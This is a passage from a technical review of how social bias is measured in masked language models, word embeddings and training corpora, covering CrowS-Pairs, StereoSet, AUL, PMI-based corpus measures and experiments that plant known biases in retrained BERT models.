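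CrowS-Pairs had a similar problem. When Pikuliak and colleagues negated its gender sentences, so that "weak" became "not weak", the original and negated scores had a correlation of 0.87. This may partly reflect how poorly models of this size handle negation.

These datasets still contain some signal, since the rewritten StereoSet sentences consistently scored lower than the originals. Pikuliak and colleagues propose using the difference between the two scores as the bias score. They also criticize the lack of significance tests. These tests matter because chance alone could explain some scores. CrowS-Pairs has 60 pairs about disability, and a model that chose at random would score between about 37% and 63% on them 95% of the time. BERT's score of 61.7% is within that range.

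### Scoring without hiding any words

In *Unmasking the Mask*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2022) argue against hiding words at all, because a model guessing a hidden word favours frequent words whatever the context, and the words for advantaged groups tend to be more frequent. In a corpus of three billion tokens from Wikipedia and books, they found that the advantaged group's words had a higher average frequency rank in all nine CrowS-Pairs categories.

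Their alternative, All Unmasked Likelihood (AUL), shows the model the complete sentence and has it reproduce every word:

AUL(S) = mean of log P(w | S) over all words w in S

The model can get a word wrong even when nothing is hidden, because it works from a compressed representation of the sentence. BERT's top choice was correct for 83% of the shared words in CrowS-Pairs with nothing hidden, and for 63% when each word was hidden in turn. A variant, AULA, weights each word by the attention the model gives it, as a measure of the word's importance.

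To show the effect of word frequency, Kaneko and Bollegala ran a control in which they hid every word of the CrowS-Pairs sentences. They report separate results for pairs biased towards an advantaged group, such as "She/He addressed the shareholders as the CEO", and pairs biased towards a disadvantaged one, such as "Women/Men are always too sensitive about things". With every word hidden, a score unaffected by word frequency would be 50% for both.

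| Model | All hidden, advantaged | All hidden, disadvantaged | AUL, advantaged | AUL, disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 54.13 | 47.36 | 49.54 | 53.49 |
| RoBERTa | 65.14 | 37.05 | 51.38 | 64.26 |
| ALBERT | 55.05 | 45.35 | 55.05 | 52.95 |

The results above and below 50% reflect the same preference, because the sentence counted as more stereotypical names the advantaged group in the first kind of pair and the disadvantaged group in the second. RoBERTa therefore favoured the advantaged group's sentence in about 65% of the first kind and 63% of the second, even though it saw none of the sentences' words. The effect was much smaller for BERT and ALBERT.

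Kaneko and Bollegala use this control as evidence against the CrowS-Pairs score, but computing that score never involves predicting the group words. When every word is masked, any difference between the two sentences' scores comes mainly from the group words. The control is more relevant to unmasking bias, where the model predicts group words to fill the blank. If the model generally gives "he" a higher probability, the results for every occupation in a template are affected, and dividing by the prior is meant to remove that effect.

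The same doubt applies to an example in Kaneko and Bollegala's 2021 preprint. BERT's CrowS-Pairs score was higher for "Americans are only good at positions without a lot of human interaction" than for the same sentence about immigrants, while AULA reversed the order. Kaneko and Bollegala attribute this to frequency, because "Americans" occurs 116,064 times in the corpus and "immigrants" 53,054 times. But frequency could only have acted indirectly, by changing the probabilities of the other words.

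AUL agrees better with human judgements than the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores do. Kaneko and Bollegala tested how well each score picks out the pairs that most annotators considered biased, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For BERT, AULA reached 0.71 and AUL 0.68, compared with 0.57 for CrowS-Pairs and 0.45 for StereoSet. However, the model may not have learned every stereotype that people recognize.

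Zalkikar and Chandra (2024) defend masking in *Measuring Social Biases in Masked Language Models by Proxy of Prediction Quality*. They want to measure bias in the task the model was trained on, so they don't consider biases associated with masked words undesirable. This seems right for a reference meant to record what a model learned from filling gaps.

### How much the wording matters

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded an existing template in four ways that barely change its meaning. For each version, they computed RoBERTa's log probability bias scores for lists of positive and negative character traits and counted how many traits had scores biased towards men.

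| Template | Positive traits leaning male | Negative traits leaning male |
|---|---|---|
| [person] is [trait] (original) | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| [person] was [trait] | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| [person] can be described as [trait] | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Average of all four rewordings | 52.5% | 55.3% |

The other two rewordings used "tends to be" and "is prone to being". With the original template, RoBERTa appears to associate most traits with women, but changing only the tense to past reverses this. The score already divides by a prior for each template, so that correction doesn't remove all of the template's influence. Wording also mattered in other tasks. In a sentiment analysis test, 13 of 40 reworded templates led to a different conclusion about gender bias. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reports findings consistent with these for a wider set of models and more varied changes to the test sentences.

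These results undermine claims about which way a model leans overall, but they are less clearly a problem when probe scores are used as a reference in correlations. A correlation ignores a score's zero point, so a new wording that shifts every trait equally towards "he" could raise the share of traits leaning male from a third to 100% without changing the correlation. Rewording harms a correlation only if it shifts some traits more than others, and the percentages don't show whether it did.

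Schröder and colleagues reply that template-based tests are unreliable mostly because researchers use too few templates. They used 113 test templates, while an earlier dataset, BEC-Pro, had five. If each template's result differed from the true average by a random error of about 0.2, the average of five templates would typically be off by 0.09, and the average of 82 by only 0.02. But averaging doesn't remove an error that all the templates share. If they were all in the present tense, for example, adding more present-tense templates would not show whether the results differ in the past tense.

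Schröder and colleagues tested their templates by recomputing the unmasking probabilities 1,000 times, each time using 90% of the templates, and checking whether the ranking of the groups changed.

| Bias | Groups | Test templates | Mean p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 82 | 0.01 |
| Religion | 4 | 34 | 0.08 |
| Ethnicity | 5 | 53 | 0.14 |

Schröder and colleagues conclude that the gender results are statistically significant and the other two are less reliable. Their stated hypothesis is that the ranking does not change, and a low p-value would normally be evidence against it. Since they treat low values as a good result, the p-value is presumably the share of runs in which the ranking did change.

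They attribute the weaker results to having fewer templates and more groups. The number of groups seems important, because ethnicity did worse than religion despite having more templates. Two groups can be ranked in only two ways, while five can be ranked in 120, so a small change in the probabilities is more likely to alter the order when there are more groups.

This is also a mild test. Leaving out a tenth of the templates is a much smaller change than having someone else write a new set, and "he" can still rank above "she" after the probabilities change a lot. The models had also just been retrained on template sentences with chosen group ratios, which may make them steadier than a model straight from its developer.

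Schröder and colleagues also trained five models on each set of ratios. The average relative difference in unmasking bias between models trained on the same ratios was 0.11 for ethnicity, 0.15 for religion and 0.29 for gender. Gender bias was the least stable across training runs, although it was the most stable across templates. For all three, unmasking bias varied less between runs than the cosine-based scores they tested.

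### Fillers that do not fit in one blank

BERT has a limited vocabulary and splits words outside it into pieces called tokens. A blank holds one token, so a probe with one blank cannot use a split word as a filler. Only five of the African American names listed in the WEAT tests were in BERT's vocabulary. Kurita and colleagues therefore used phrases with "black" and "white" instead of names for their own score.

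When two candidate words have different numbers of tokens, the researcher has to give the model a different number of blanks for each, so the two probabilities come from different inputs. Under BERT's vocabulary, the candidates have the same number of tokens in only 1,298 of StereoSet's 2,106 cases. *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* (2022) found that, for terms like "shower curtain", using one blank per word worked no better than scoring only one of the words.

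Hiding one token at a time makes words that are split into several tokens look too probable. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, give the example of "souvenir", which BERT splits into "so", "uven" and "ir". When the model can see "uven" and "ir", it can easily predict "so", even in a sentence where "souvenir" is unlikely. They propose also hiding the later tokens of the same word, so that the model has to predict "so" without them.

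Barbosa and colleagues adopted this correction because models are likely to split the names of Goan communities. However, their formula as printed adds up the log probabilities of all the words in a sentence, including the group's name, so it brings back the frequency effect that the CrowS-Pairs score was designed to avoid.

Some groups have no suitable single-word name. For religion, Schröder and colleagues used "church", "mosque", "synagogue" and "mandir" as fillers, in templates like "I saw the nurse at the [blank]". For ethnicity, they used place names such as "africa", "europe" and "qatar", for example as the home of the nurse's family. These probes measure associations with buildings and places, which may differ from associations with people. The fillers also differ in frequency, and unmasking bias does not correct for that.

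Grammar can be an obstacle too, especially in languages with more grammatical gender than English. For the log probability bias score, *The BIAS Detection Framework* initially replaced full sentences with just the two words side by side.

### What the probe reads

A probe and a cosine-based score also read different parts of the model. BERT computes a vector h for the blank from the rest of the sentence. Its output layer has a vector v and a constant b for every word in the vocabulary. It takes the dot product of h and v, adds b, and converts the results into probabilities. For two fillers, this gives

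log( P(she) / P(he) ) = h · (v_she − v_he) + b_she − b_he

The first term resembles RIPA, because it is a dot product with a direction from "he" to "she". But h is the vector for the blank, whereas a cosine-based score uses a vector for "nurse" or for the whole sentence, and ignores its length. The constants have no counterpart in a cosine-based score. If engineers raised the constant for "he", every unmasking bias would move towards "he" and no cosine would change. (The log probability bias score would not change either, because the constants cancel when we subtract the prior.)

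A cosine-based score can therefore disagree with a probe even if both are accurate. The vector for "nurse" might contain gender information that the model hardly uses when it fills in a blank. That information could still affect other systems. Kaneko and Bollegala point out that many applications, such as sentiment classifiers, use a model's sentence embeddings without using it to fill in blanks.

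## How is bias in a text corpus measured, and how closely do static word vectors follow it?

Cosine-based scores can also be compared with bias in the training text. Researchers measure this bias by counting how often a target word such as "nurse" occurs near each group's words. They turn these counts into a score in several ways, and a word can be biased by one method but not by another.

### Three measures from the same counts

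Suppose a corpus has 3,000,000 words close to "he" and 1,000,000 close to "she". The table gives invented counts for four occupations among them.

| Word | Near "he" | Near "she" | Male share | PMI difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 900 | 100 | 0.90 | −1.10 | ±0.21 |
| clerk | 300 | 100 | 0.75 | 0 | ±0.23 |
| nurse | 300 | 300 | 0.50 | 1.10 | ±0.16 |
| farrier | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | ±2.26 |

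The male share is the count near "he" divided by the sum of both counts. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, she) = log( P(w, she) / (P(w) × P(she)) )

When we subtract PMI(w, he) from this, the frequency of w itself cancels:

PMI difference = log( P(w | she) / P(w | he) )

Here P(w | she) is the share of the words near "she" that are w. "Nurse" makes up 300 in 1,000,000 words near "she" and 300 in 3,000,000 near "he", so the ratio of the two shares is 3 and its natural logarithm is 1.10. A positive value means the word makes up a larger share of the words near "she" than of those near "he".

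The log odds ratio uses odds instead of shares, so the value for "nurse" near "she" is 300 / 999,700 rather than 300 / 1,000,000. For every word in the table, the log odds ratio equals the PMI difference to two decimal places. The two measures differ noticeably only when the target word makes up a large share of the words near "she" or "he". If the target made up half of the words near "she" and a quarter of those near "he", the PMI difference would be 0.69 and the log odds ratio would be 1.10.

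Because "he" is more common than "she" in this corpus, the male share and the PMI difference disagree about which words are neutral. "Nurse" is neutral by its share but leans female by its PMI difference, while "clerk" is mostly male by its share but neutral by its PMI difference. Both measures rank the words in the same order, because the PMI difference is a constant plus the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts. The share describes what a reader of the corpus would see, whereas the PMI difference corrects for how common "he" and "she" are overall. Choosing between them is similar to choosing between unmasking bias and the log probability bias score.

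In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) counted gendered words in sentences that mention any of 220 occupations, using a sample of Dolma, an open training corpus of three trillion tokens. Only 28 occupations occurred more often with female words, led by "homemaker" at 84.8%. Their bias score, the distance from an even split, was 0.37 for construction jobs and 0.01 for healthcare support. If male words are more common than female ones in Dolma, as they are in Wikipedia, healthcare support would show a clear female bias by PMI, because an even split would be more female than the corpus as a whole.

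Rare words are a problem for every measure. "Farrier" has the same scores as "clerk", but they are based on only four occurrences. Without the one sentence containing "she", the male share for "farrier" would be 1 and its PMI difference would be the logarithm of zero. Adding a small constant to both counts avoids this, but the result then depends largely on the constant. With counts of 3 and 0, adding 0.01 gives a score of −4.61 and adding 1 gives −0.29.

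The intervals in the table use a formula from Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*:

95% interval = PMI difference ± 1.96 × √(1/count near "she" + 1/count near "he")

In Valentini and colleagues' Wikipedia corpus, "nurse" had a PMI difference of 1.32, so it was 3.7 times as likely to occur in a female context as in a male one. Confidence intervals for the PMI difference showed a significant lean for most occupations. A permutation test on word2vec vectors, which shuffled the gender words between the two lists, found a significant lean for only two. Valentini and colleagues conclude that permutation tests are too weak for short lists. But the two methods also test different things, since the interval accounts for chance in the counts, while the permutation test checks whether the result depends on which gender words are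 in which list. The interval is probably also too narrow, because it treats occurrences of a word as independent, even though a single biography of a female farrier could supply twenty occurrences of "farrier".

### Choices that change the counts

Researchers also have to decide what counts as "near". Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, tried two definitions on the same texts. One gave equal weight to the ten words on either side of the target. The other counted words at any distance, but reduced the weight by 5% with each further word. On Penn Treebank, a widely used collection of articles, the average absolute bias score was 0.83 with the fixed window and 3.81 with the unlimited one. On a sample of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the scores were 0.72 and 0.77. The CNN and Daily Mail sample looks slightly less biased than Penn Treebank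 with the fixed window, but only about a fifth as biased with the unlimited one.

These averages also need some caution because the formula, as printed, corrects for each gender's frequency twice. This moves every word towards the rarer gender by the same amount, so "clerk" in the invented corpus would score 1.10 instead of 0. The shift changes the average absolute score but not the order of the words.

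A small window around the target word mostly captures words that describe it, while a large one captures the topic of the passage. *Rewriting History* (2025) uses the whole document as the window. To test how training text affects a model, it changes every pronoun of the stereotypical gender in documents that mention a given profession.

The choice of group words also affects the measured bias. *SPAGBias* (2026), which studies associations between gender and places, includes "husband" and "wife" in its lists. With such lists, "the nurse phoned her husband" adds one female and one male word to the count for "nurse", although the sentence suggests that the nurse is a woman.

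*SPAGBias* also corrects for frequency. For each gender, it divides the number of sentences containing both the place and a word for that gender by a total for that gender, then converts the two rates into shares. If the total covers the whole corpus, this is the PMI difference in another form, and "nurse" in the invented table would have a female share of 0.75. But the printed definition limits the total to gender words "associated with" the place. Read literally, this definition would give both genders roughly the same rate, and nearly every place a share close to 0.5.

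A corpus with equal numbers of male and female words can still be biased. GAP is a set of Wikipedia passages with as many feminine pronouns as masculine ones, but the survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) reports that the two kinds of pronoun differ in the occupations, roles and traits they occur with. Raw counts and PMI also give different results in GAP. Masculine pronouns occur with male-stereotyped occupations 702 times, yet these occupations are the only category with a negative average PMI, which means they occur with gendered words less often than chance would predict.

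Simple counting also ignores whom a pronoun refers to, so "She thanked the engineer" counts as a female context for "engineer". Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, instead used a classifier to label the gender of each mention of 15 occupations in about 2.1 million instructions and responses used to train OLMo 3, a fully open generative model. Female words were 7.7% more common than male ones overall, but most of the occupations had mainly male mentions. Part of this contrast comes from the choice of occupations, which Gadhia and colleagues drew from three groups, two of them mostly male in US labour statistics. A classifier can also add stereotypes, for example by labelling an engineer of unstated gender as male.

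In languages with grammatical gender, measuring gender bias also requires separating words that refer to people from those that don't. In Spanish, for example, "mesa" (table) is feminine but does not refer to women. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (2024) describes a method in which a language model finds the nouns and pronouns in each sentence, identifies those that refer to people, and then classifies their gender.

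### Why static vectors should follow the counts

Word2vec and GloVe are not designed to compute PMI differences, but their training leads to something similar. Imagine a matrix with a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary and a co-occurrence statistic in each cell. Both methods approximately factorise such a matrix, which means that they find short vectors whose dot products come close to the values in the cells. For the skip-gram version of word2vec, the values are PMIs minus a constant:

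w · c_she ≈ PMI(w, she) − log k

Here w is the target word's vector, c_she is the vector that "she" has as a neighbour, and k is the number of random words the program draws for each real neighbour. Subtracting the same expression for "he" removes the constant:

w · (c_she − c_he) ≈ PMI(w, she) − PMI(w, he) = log( P(w | she) / P(w | he) )

The right-hand side is the PMI difference from the table. Bias scores use the ordinary vectors of "she" and "he" rather than their neighbour vectors, so Ethayarajh and colleagues also assume that each word's two vectors are proportional. The dot product of w with "she" minus "he" is then proportional to the PMI difference, and so is RIPA, which is that dot product divided by the length of the difference vector. The same result holds for GloVe, whose matrix contains logarithms of co-occurrence counts, if the constants it learns for each word match the logarithms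 of the words' frequencies.

Cosines break this link because they also divide by the lengths of the vectors for "she" and "he". In these models, the square of a vector's length grows roughly linearly with the logarithm of the word's frequency. A target word with the same positive dot product with both pronouns therefore has a higher cosine with the rarer one, and WEAT gives it a score of zero only if "she" and "he" are equally common.

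The derivation also assumes that the vectors reproduce the matrix exactly, which they cannot do in practice. The Wikipedia vocabulary that Valentini and colleagues used in 2021 had 173,056 words, so its matrix would have about 30 billion cells. Two 300-number vectors for each word contain only about 104 million numbers in total.

### What the vectors add

Ethayarajh and colleagues measured how much this approximation changes gender associations. They trained word2vec on Wikipedia and compared each word's RIPA with the value that its co-occurrence counts imply. The table shows average absolute values.

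| Group of words | Implied by the corpus | In the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered by definition, such as "queen" (164 words) | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| Stereotyped, such as "nurse" (68 words) | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| Randomly chosen neutral words (200 words) | 0.125 | 0.119 |

The female lean of "nurse" grew from 0.190 to 1.047, while that of "doctor" shrank from 0.135 to 0.059. "Architect" went from a slight female lean to a male one. Ethayarajh and colleagues had to estimate two constants to put both columns on one scale, so the exact amount of amplification is uncertain. The contrast between the groups is more convincing, since a wrong constant would have affected neutral words too.

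They attribute the amplification to second-order similarity. Two words have first-order similarity if they often occur together, and second-order similarity if they occur with the same other words. *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence* (Rekabsaz, West and colleagues, 2018) shows how second-order similarity affects a bias score. It uses vectors in which each number belongs to a known context word, so the words that contribute most can be identified. For "nurse", the largest contributions on the female side included "midwife", "matron" and "Filipina", and on the male side "enlisted", "surgeon" and "electrician". A cosine-based score for "nurse" therefore partly reflects its similarity to other jobs.

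Rekabsaz and colleagues argue that first-order scores are more accurate because they correlate better with the share of women in US occupations. This is weak evidence about corpus bias, because text need not match the labour market. A measure that measured bias in the text perfectly might correlate less well with employment than a flawed one. When data are sparse, second-order similarity can also use synonyms to detect associations that direct counts miss.

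Valentini and colleagues found almost no difference on a similar test. Correlations with the share of women in each occupation were 0.69 for the PMI difference and 0.71 for both skip-gram and GloVe. Giving less weight to words with noisy counts raised the PMI figure to 0.79. This adjustment isn't available for cosine-based scores because they come without a noise estimate. The similar correlations don't show that the measures agree with one another, since two scores that correlate at 0.69 and 0.71 with a third quantity could in principle be uncorrelated with each other.

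### Tracing WEAT back to the text

*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet et al.) compares bias in a corpus with bias in its word vectors more directly. It computes WEAT for 2,000 randomly generated word sets, once in GloVe vectors trained on 20 years of New York Times articles and once in the corpus's positive PMI (PPMI) matrix, which contains the PMI values with negative ones set to zero. Each row of this matrix serves as a very long vector for one word, so the WEAT formula works on it unchanged.

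The R-squared between GloVe's WEAT scores and the PPMI version was 0.725 (r of about 0.85), so GloVe's scores largely follow the corpus, with a little over a quarter of the variation unexplained. Some of that variation is noise, because retraining GloVe on the same articles changes the result. For science and arts words against male and female words, the effect size was 1.14, with a standard deviation of 0.12 between runs. But the PPMI version of WEAT also compares whole rows, so this result shows how well two second-order measures agree, not how well GloVe follows direct counts of "nurse" near "she".

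Brunet and colleagues also tested whether they could predict how removing certain documents from the training text would change WEAT. They subtracted a document's contribution from GloVe's co-occurrence counts, then used an approximation to estimate how the vectors of the WEAT words would shift. The approximation held GloVe's neighbour vectors and constants fixed. They then recomputed WEAT from the shifted vectors.

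To check the predictions, they removed sets of documents and retrained. They used sets because the effect of a single document would disappear in the variation between training runs. The R-squared between predicted and actual results was at least 0.985 for both corpora and both WEAT tests. Many sets consisted of documents with extreme predicted effects, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. But the randomly chosen sets also behaved as expected, and only 2 of 36 changed WEAT significantly, compared with 38 of the 40 targeted sets.

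WEAT in GloVe depends predictably on the training text, but simple co-occurrence statistics do poorly at identifying which parts of the text affect it most. In Simple English Wikipedia, removing the ten documents that the PPMI matrix identified as most bias-increasing reduced WEAT by 4%, compared with 40% for the ten that the approximation identified. Some of the most influential New York Times articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms for them.

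Rare words have a disproportionate influence on the bias score. Many of the articles that most affected the effect size contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists, and removing just 0.07% of the articles could reverse its sign. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) estimates the uncertainty in each GloVe vector's position and uses it to compute an interval that shows how uncertain the WEAT score is. Researchers can then keep rare surnames in a study of ethnic bias instead of dropping them.

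### Bias scores in shuffled text

If cosine-based scores followed only co-occurrence, they would show no bias in text whose words are in random order. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, tested this by shuffling English Wikipedia five times, which kept each word's frequency but removed its context. They trained word2vec and GloVe on each shuffled version and averaged the bias scores. The scores used eight male words, which occur 24.8 million times in the corpus, and eight female words, which occur 8.4 million times. The ratio is about three to one, as in the invented table.

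The scores still showed bias. In both GloVe and word2vec, the average male lean grew with the target word's frequency and was large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences. Rare words leaned female in GloVe and slightly male in word2vec. Vector length cannot be the whole explanation. Common words have high positive cosines with one another in shuffled text, and length alone would push such words towards the rarer gender.

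In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) left the word order intact but made "he" rarer. They dropped sentences containing "he" at random until it occurred 1,000,000, 100,000 or 10,000 times, down from about 11.8 million. The frequency of "she" hardly changed. On average, random removal does not change which words occur near "he". If we removed two thirds of the "he" sentences from the invented corpus, "engineer" would occur 300 times among 1,000,000 words near "he". Its male share would fall from 0.90 to 0.75, but its PMI difference would still be −1.10.

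The vectors behaved differently. In GloVe, common words moved towards "she" as "he" became rarer, while less common words moved towards "he". When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler". In FastText, a relative of word2vec that also uses parts of words, every group of words ended up leaning female. In word2vec, mainly very common words shifted. Pairs of words for ethnicity ("african" and "european") and wealth ("rich" and "poor") gave similar results.

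GloVe shifts the scores of common and rare words in opposite directions, which no simple measure of co-occurrence would do. A corpus with far more "she" than "he" is arguably more female, but that would justify only a shift of all words towards "she", as the male share would show. Because GloVe's shifts differ with the target word's frequency, they can also raise or lower a correlation with corpus counts.

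Valentini and colleagues trained vectors on shuffled text with 78 combinations of method and settings, and similarity depended on word frequency in all of them, so the problem doesn't seem to come from a particular choice of settings. They suggest choosing group words with similar frequencies, or randomly duplicating documents until the frequencies match. Both are difficult with long word lists, since duplicating a document to add one word also adds all its other words.

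The PMI difference avoids most of this distortion and, unlike a difference in cosines, can be interpreted directly as a ratio of probabilities. In the shuffled text, Valentini and colleagues found no clear trend with frequency, but the scores leaned slightly male at every frequency when they should have been zero. The lean did not fade for common target words, so noise in the counts probably doesn't fully explain it. Noise lowers the average logarithm of a count, and counts for the rarer gender are noisier, but this effect should fade as target words become more common. In the original Wikipedia text, the scores also became more scattered as target words became rarer, so the PMI difference is most useful as a reference for occupations that occur often with both groups.

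## When bias is planted in training data, do cosine-based scores find it?

A formula links static embeddings to word counts, but no such formula exists for BERT, and nobody controlled the biases in BERT's original training text. In two studies, published in 2021 and 2023, Sarah Schröder and colleagues at Bielefeld University therefore planted biases of known size in new training text and checked whether cosine-based scores recovered them. For gender, the best scores recovered much of the planted bias but made large errors on individual occupations. For ethnicity and religion, most scores recovered little.

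### How to plant a bias

The experimenters first assign each occupation a gender ratio, such as 60% male and 40% female for "nurse". They insert the occupation into templates such as "[blank] is a nurse" and "the nurse enjoyed [blank] lunch", and fill each blank with a pronoun drawn at random according to that ratio. With 30 templates, "nurse" gets roughly 18 male pronouns and 12 female ones. They then hide the pronouns and train the published BERT model to predict them. Because this model is already trained, they make only five passes through the new sentences.

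To check that the model learned the ratios, they mask the pronouns in a separate set of templates and compute each occupation's unmasking bias. They then compute the cosine-based scores for the same model and compare these scores with the ratios.

Schröder and colleagues deliberately chose the ratios at random, so a retrained BERT may associate plumbers with women. If the ratios matched real stereotypes, a score could do well by reflecting what BERT had learned before the experiment. Each occupation also has its own ratio, whereas *Comparing Intrinsic Gender Bias Evaluation Measures without using Human Annotated Examples* (2023) varies a single rate of bias for the whole model.

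| | 2021 study | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of bias | Gender | Gender, ethnicity, religion |
| Occupations | 258 | 100 |
| Training templates | 30 | 165 |
| Test templates | 20 | 113 |
| Distributions of ratios | 66 | 16 |
| Models | 330 | 80 |
| Check that the model learned | R-squared above 0.7 | r of at least 0.85, or the best of five attempts |

The two checks are about equally strict.

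### Gender bias, occupation by occupation

In the 2021 study, Schröder and colleagues drew the male share for each occupation from a normal distribution. They varied its mean from 0.25 to 0.75, which changes the skew, and its standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.35, which changes the stereotype. They trained five models for each of the 66 combinations. With 30% of the sentences set aside for validation, each occupation had only about 21 training sentences. Chance typically moved a planted male share of 60% by about 11 percentage points, so they compared the scores with the actual ratios in the training sentences rather than the intended ones.

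The R-squared between score and ratio averaged about 0.4 for WEAT and SAME, which have the same result because their word-level scores differ only by a constant factor. It averaged about 0.1 for Direct Bias and 0 for MAC. The MAC result is expected, since MAC doesn't compare the groups with each other.

An R-squared of 0.4 corresponds to an r of about 0.63. If the male shares have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, predicting each occupation's share from its bias score would leave a typical error of about 15 points. That is accurate enough to detect a tendency across many occupations, but not to measure the model's bias about a single one, such as nursing.

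This result also bears on whether the reported failures of cosine-based scores come from flaws in particular formulas or from a limit on what geometry can reveal about bias, a question Schröder and colleagues raised in their 2024 analysis. SAME meets both of their requirements for a sound score but left more than half of the variation unexplained, so better formulas alone are unlikely to fix these failures.

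The results also varied widely between models. Schröder and colleagues suggest that some models represent the bias in a non-linear way, which affects how they fill in masked tokens but does not show up in cosines. A simpler explanation may be the spread of the planted ratios, which was much wider in some models than in others. The same amount of error in a score lowers R-squared more when the ratios are close together. For example, error that gives an R-squared of 0.4 when the ratios have a standard deviation of 0.2 would give about 0.14 at a standard deviation of 0.1 and 0.67 at 0.35. One could separate the two explanations by checking how much R-squared varies between models trained on the same ratios.

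### Why Direct Bias did worse than SAME

Direct Bias finds its gender direction with PCA, which one or two unusual word pairs can skew, while SAME uses an average. Schröder and colleagues tested whether this explains the gap between the two scores. They selected models in which SAME had a correlation of at least 0.6 and measured the angle between the two directions. The angle averaged 10.9 degrees in models where Direct Bias did about as well as SAME, and 17.6 degrees in models where it did much worse.

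This supports their explanation, but 17.6 degrees is not a large error, because a direction that far off still has a cosine of 0.95 with the average direction. An error of this size would ruin the score only if occupations differed several times more along the part of the direction unrelated to gender than along the gender part. This is possible in a model with 768 dimensions, since occupations differ in many ways besides gender.

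Part of the gap probably comes from how the scores were tested rather than from PCA. Direct Bias takes absolute values, so it does not record which gender an occupation leans towards. Schröder and colleagues therefore compared it with the distance of each ratio from 0.5, while they compared SAME, which keeps its sign, with the ratio itself. The test for Direct Bias is harder. If a signed score has an R-squared of 0.4 with ratios centred on 0.5, and both are normally distributed, the R-squared between the score's absolute value and the ratios' distance from 0.5 is only about 0.13, close to the result for Direct Bias. The loss is smaller when most of the ratios are on the same side of 0.5, as they were in many of the 66 distributions, so the difference in tests cannot explain the whole gap. A fairer comparison would keep the sign of the cosine with the PCA direction.

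### Scores for the whole list of occupations

A set-level score gives one data point per model. Schröder and colleagues compared these scores with three summaries of the unmasking bias: its mean over all occupations, its standard deviation, and its average distance from 0.5. They used the probe as the reference here because it reflects what the model learned.

Only their skew score was significantly related to the mean planted male share, with an R-squared of 0.21. This is low, given that the mean ranged from 25% to 75%. The reason may be that the constants in BERT's output layer affect the probabilities of pronouns but not the cosines. Training can therefore raise the probability of one gender's pronouns for all occupations without moving the occupations' vectors. A cosine-based skew score would then miss this bias in the model's output, even if it described the vectors accurately.

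The stereotype score did best on both the standard deviation and the average distance from 0.5. SAME came next and WEAT's effect size did worse, though all three were significantly related to the standard deviation. Direct Bias and MAC again did poorly.

The test was unfair to WEAT, however. Schröder and colleagues formed its two lists of occupations from people's ratings of real-world stereotypes. The planted ratios were random, so the lists were unrelated to the planted bias. Any gap between the lists would mostly be left over from BERT's original training, while the planted ratios would increase the spread within each list.

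This could even reverse the relation between the planted bias and the score. If the leftover gap is 0.02 and the standard deviation within each list is 0.01, the effect size is 1.41. If a stronger planted bias then raises the standard deviation to 0.02 but leaves the gap unchanged, the effect size falls to 0.89. R-squared doesn't show a relation's direction, so a significant R-squared for WEAT might mean its score fell as the bias grew.

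### Adding ethnicity and religion

Schröder and colleagues extended the design in 2023 to five ethnic groups (black, white, Asian, Hispanic and Arab) and four religious groups (Christian, Muslim, Jewish and Hindu). They used more varied templates, and computed the cosine-based scores from the same test sentences they used for the probe, so differences in wording could not cause the two to disagree.

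They also generated the ratios differently. For gender, they chose the minority at random and drew its share at random between a lower and an upper limit. The 16 distributions combine four lower limits, from 2.5% to 10%, with four upper limits, from 40% to 47.5%. For ethnicity, four groups got small shares and the fifth got the rest. One setting, for example, gave each of the four between 1% and 16%, which left at least 36% for the fifth. Every occupation therefore had a majority group, so the study cannot show whether a score falsely indicates bias for an occupation that has none.

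Besides SEAT, Direct Bias and RIPA, Schröder and colleagues tested GWEAT, a version of WEAT for more than two groups, and three tests by Gonen and Goldberg that measure how the occupations group together. The neighbour test counts how many of the words closest to an occupation share its stereotype. The classification test measures how accurately a classifier separates occupations with different stereotypes, and the clustering test measures how well an algorithm finds these groups without labels.

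The table shows each score's correlation coefficient r with the planted bias in the training text and with the probe's unmasking bias.

| Score | Gender, text | Gender, probe | Ethnicity, text | Ethnicity, probe | Religion, text | Religion, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasking bias | 0.64 | | 0.67 | | 0.65 | |
| SEAT | 0.64 | 0.52 | | | | |
| Neighbour test | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
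| GWEAT | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| RIPA | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Direct Bias | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.22 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Classification test | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Clustering test | 0.16 | 0.11 | | | | |

For gender, SEAT matched the probe. Direct Bias and RIPA were much weaker, and for religion they had no useful relation with the planted bias. Their results were nearly the same throughout (correlations of 0.96 to 0.98), so vector length made little difference here. The classification and clustering tests did worst for gender, although the 2021 study had suggested that such tests might make up for what cosine-based scores miss.

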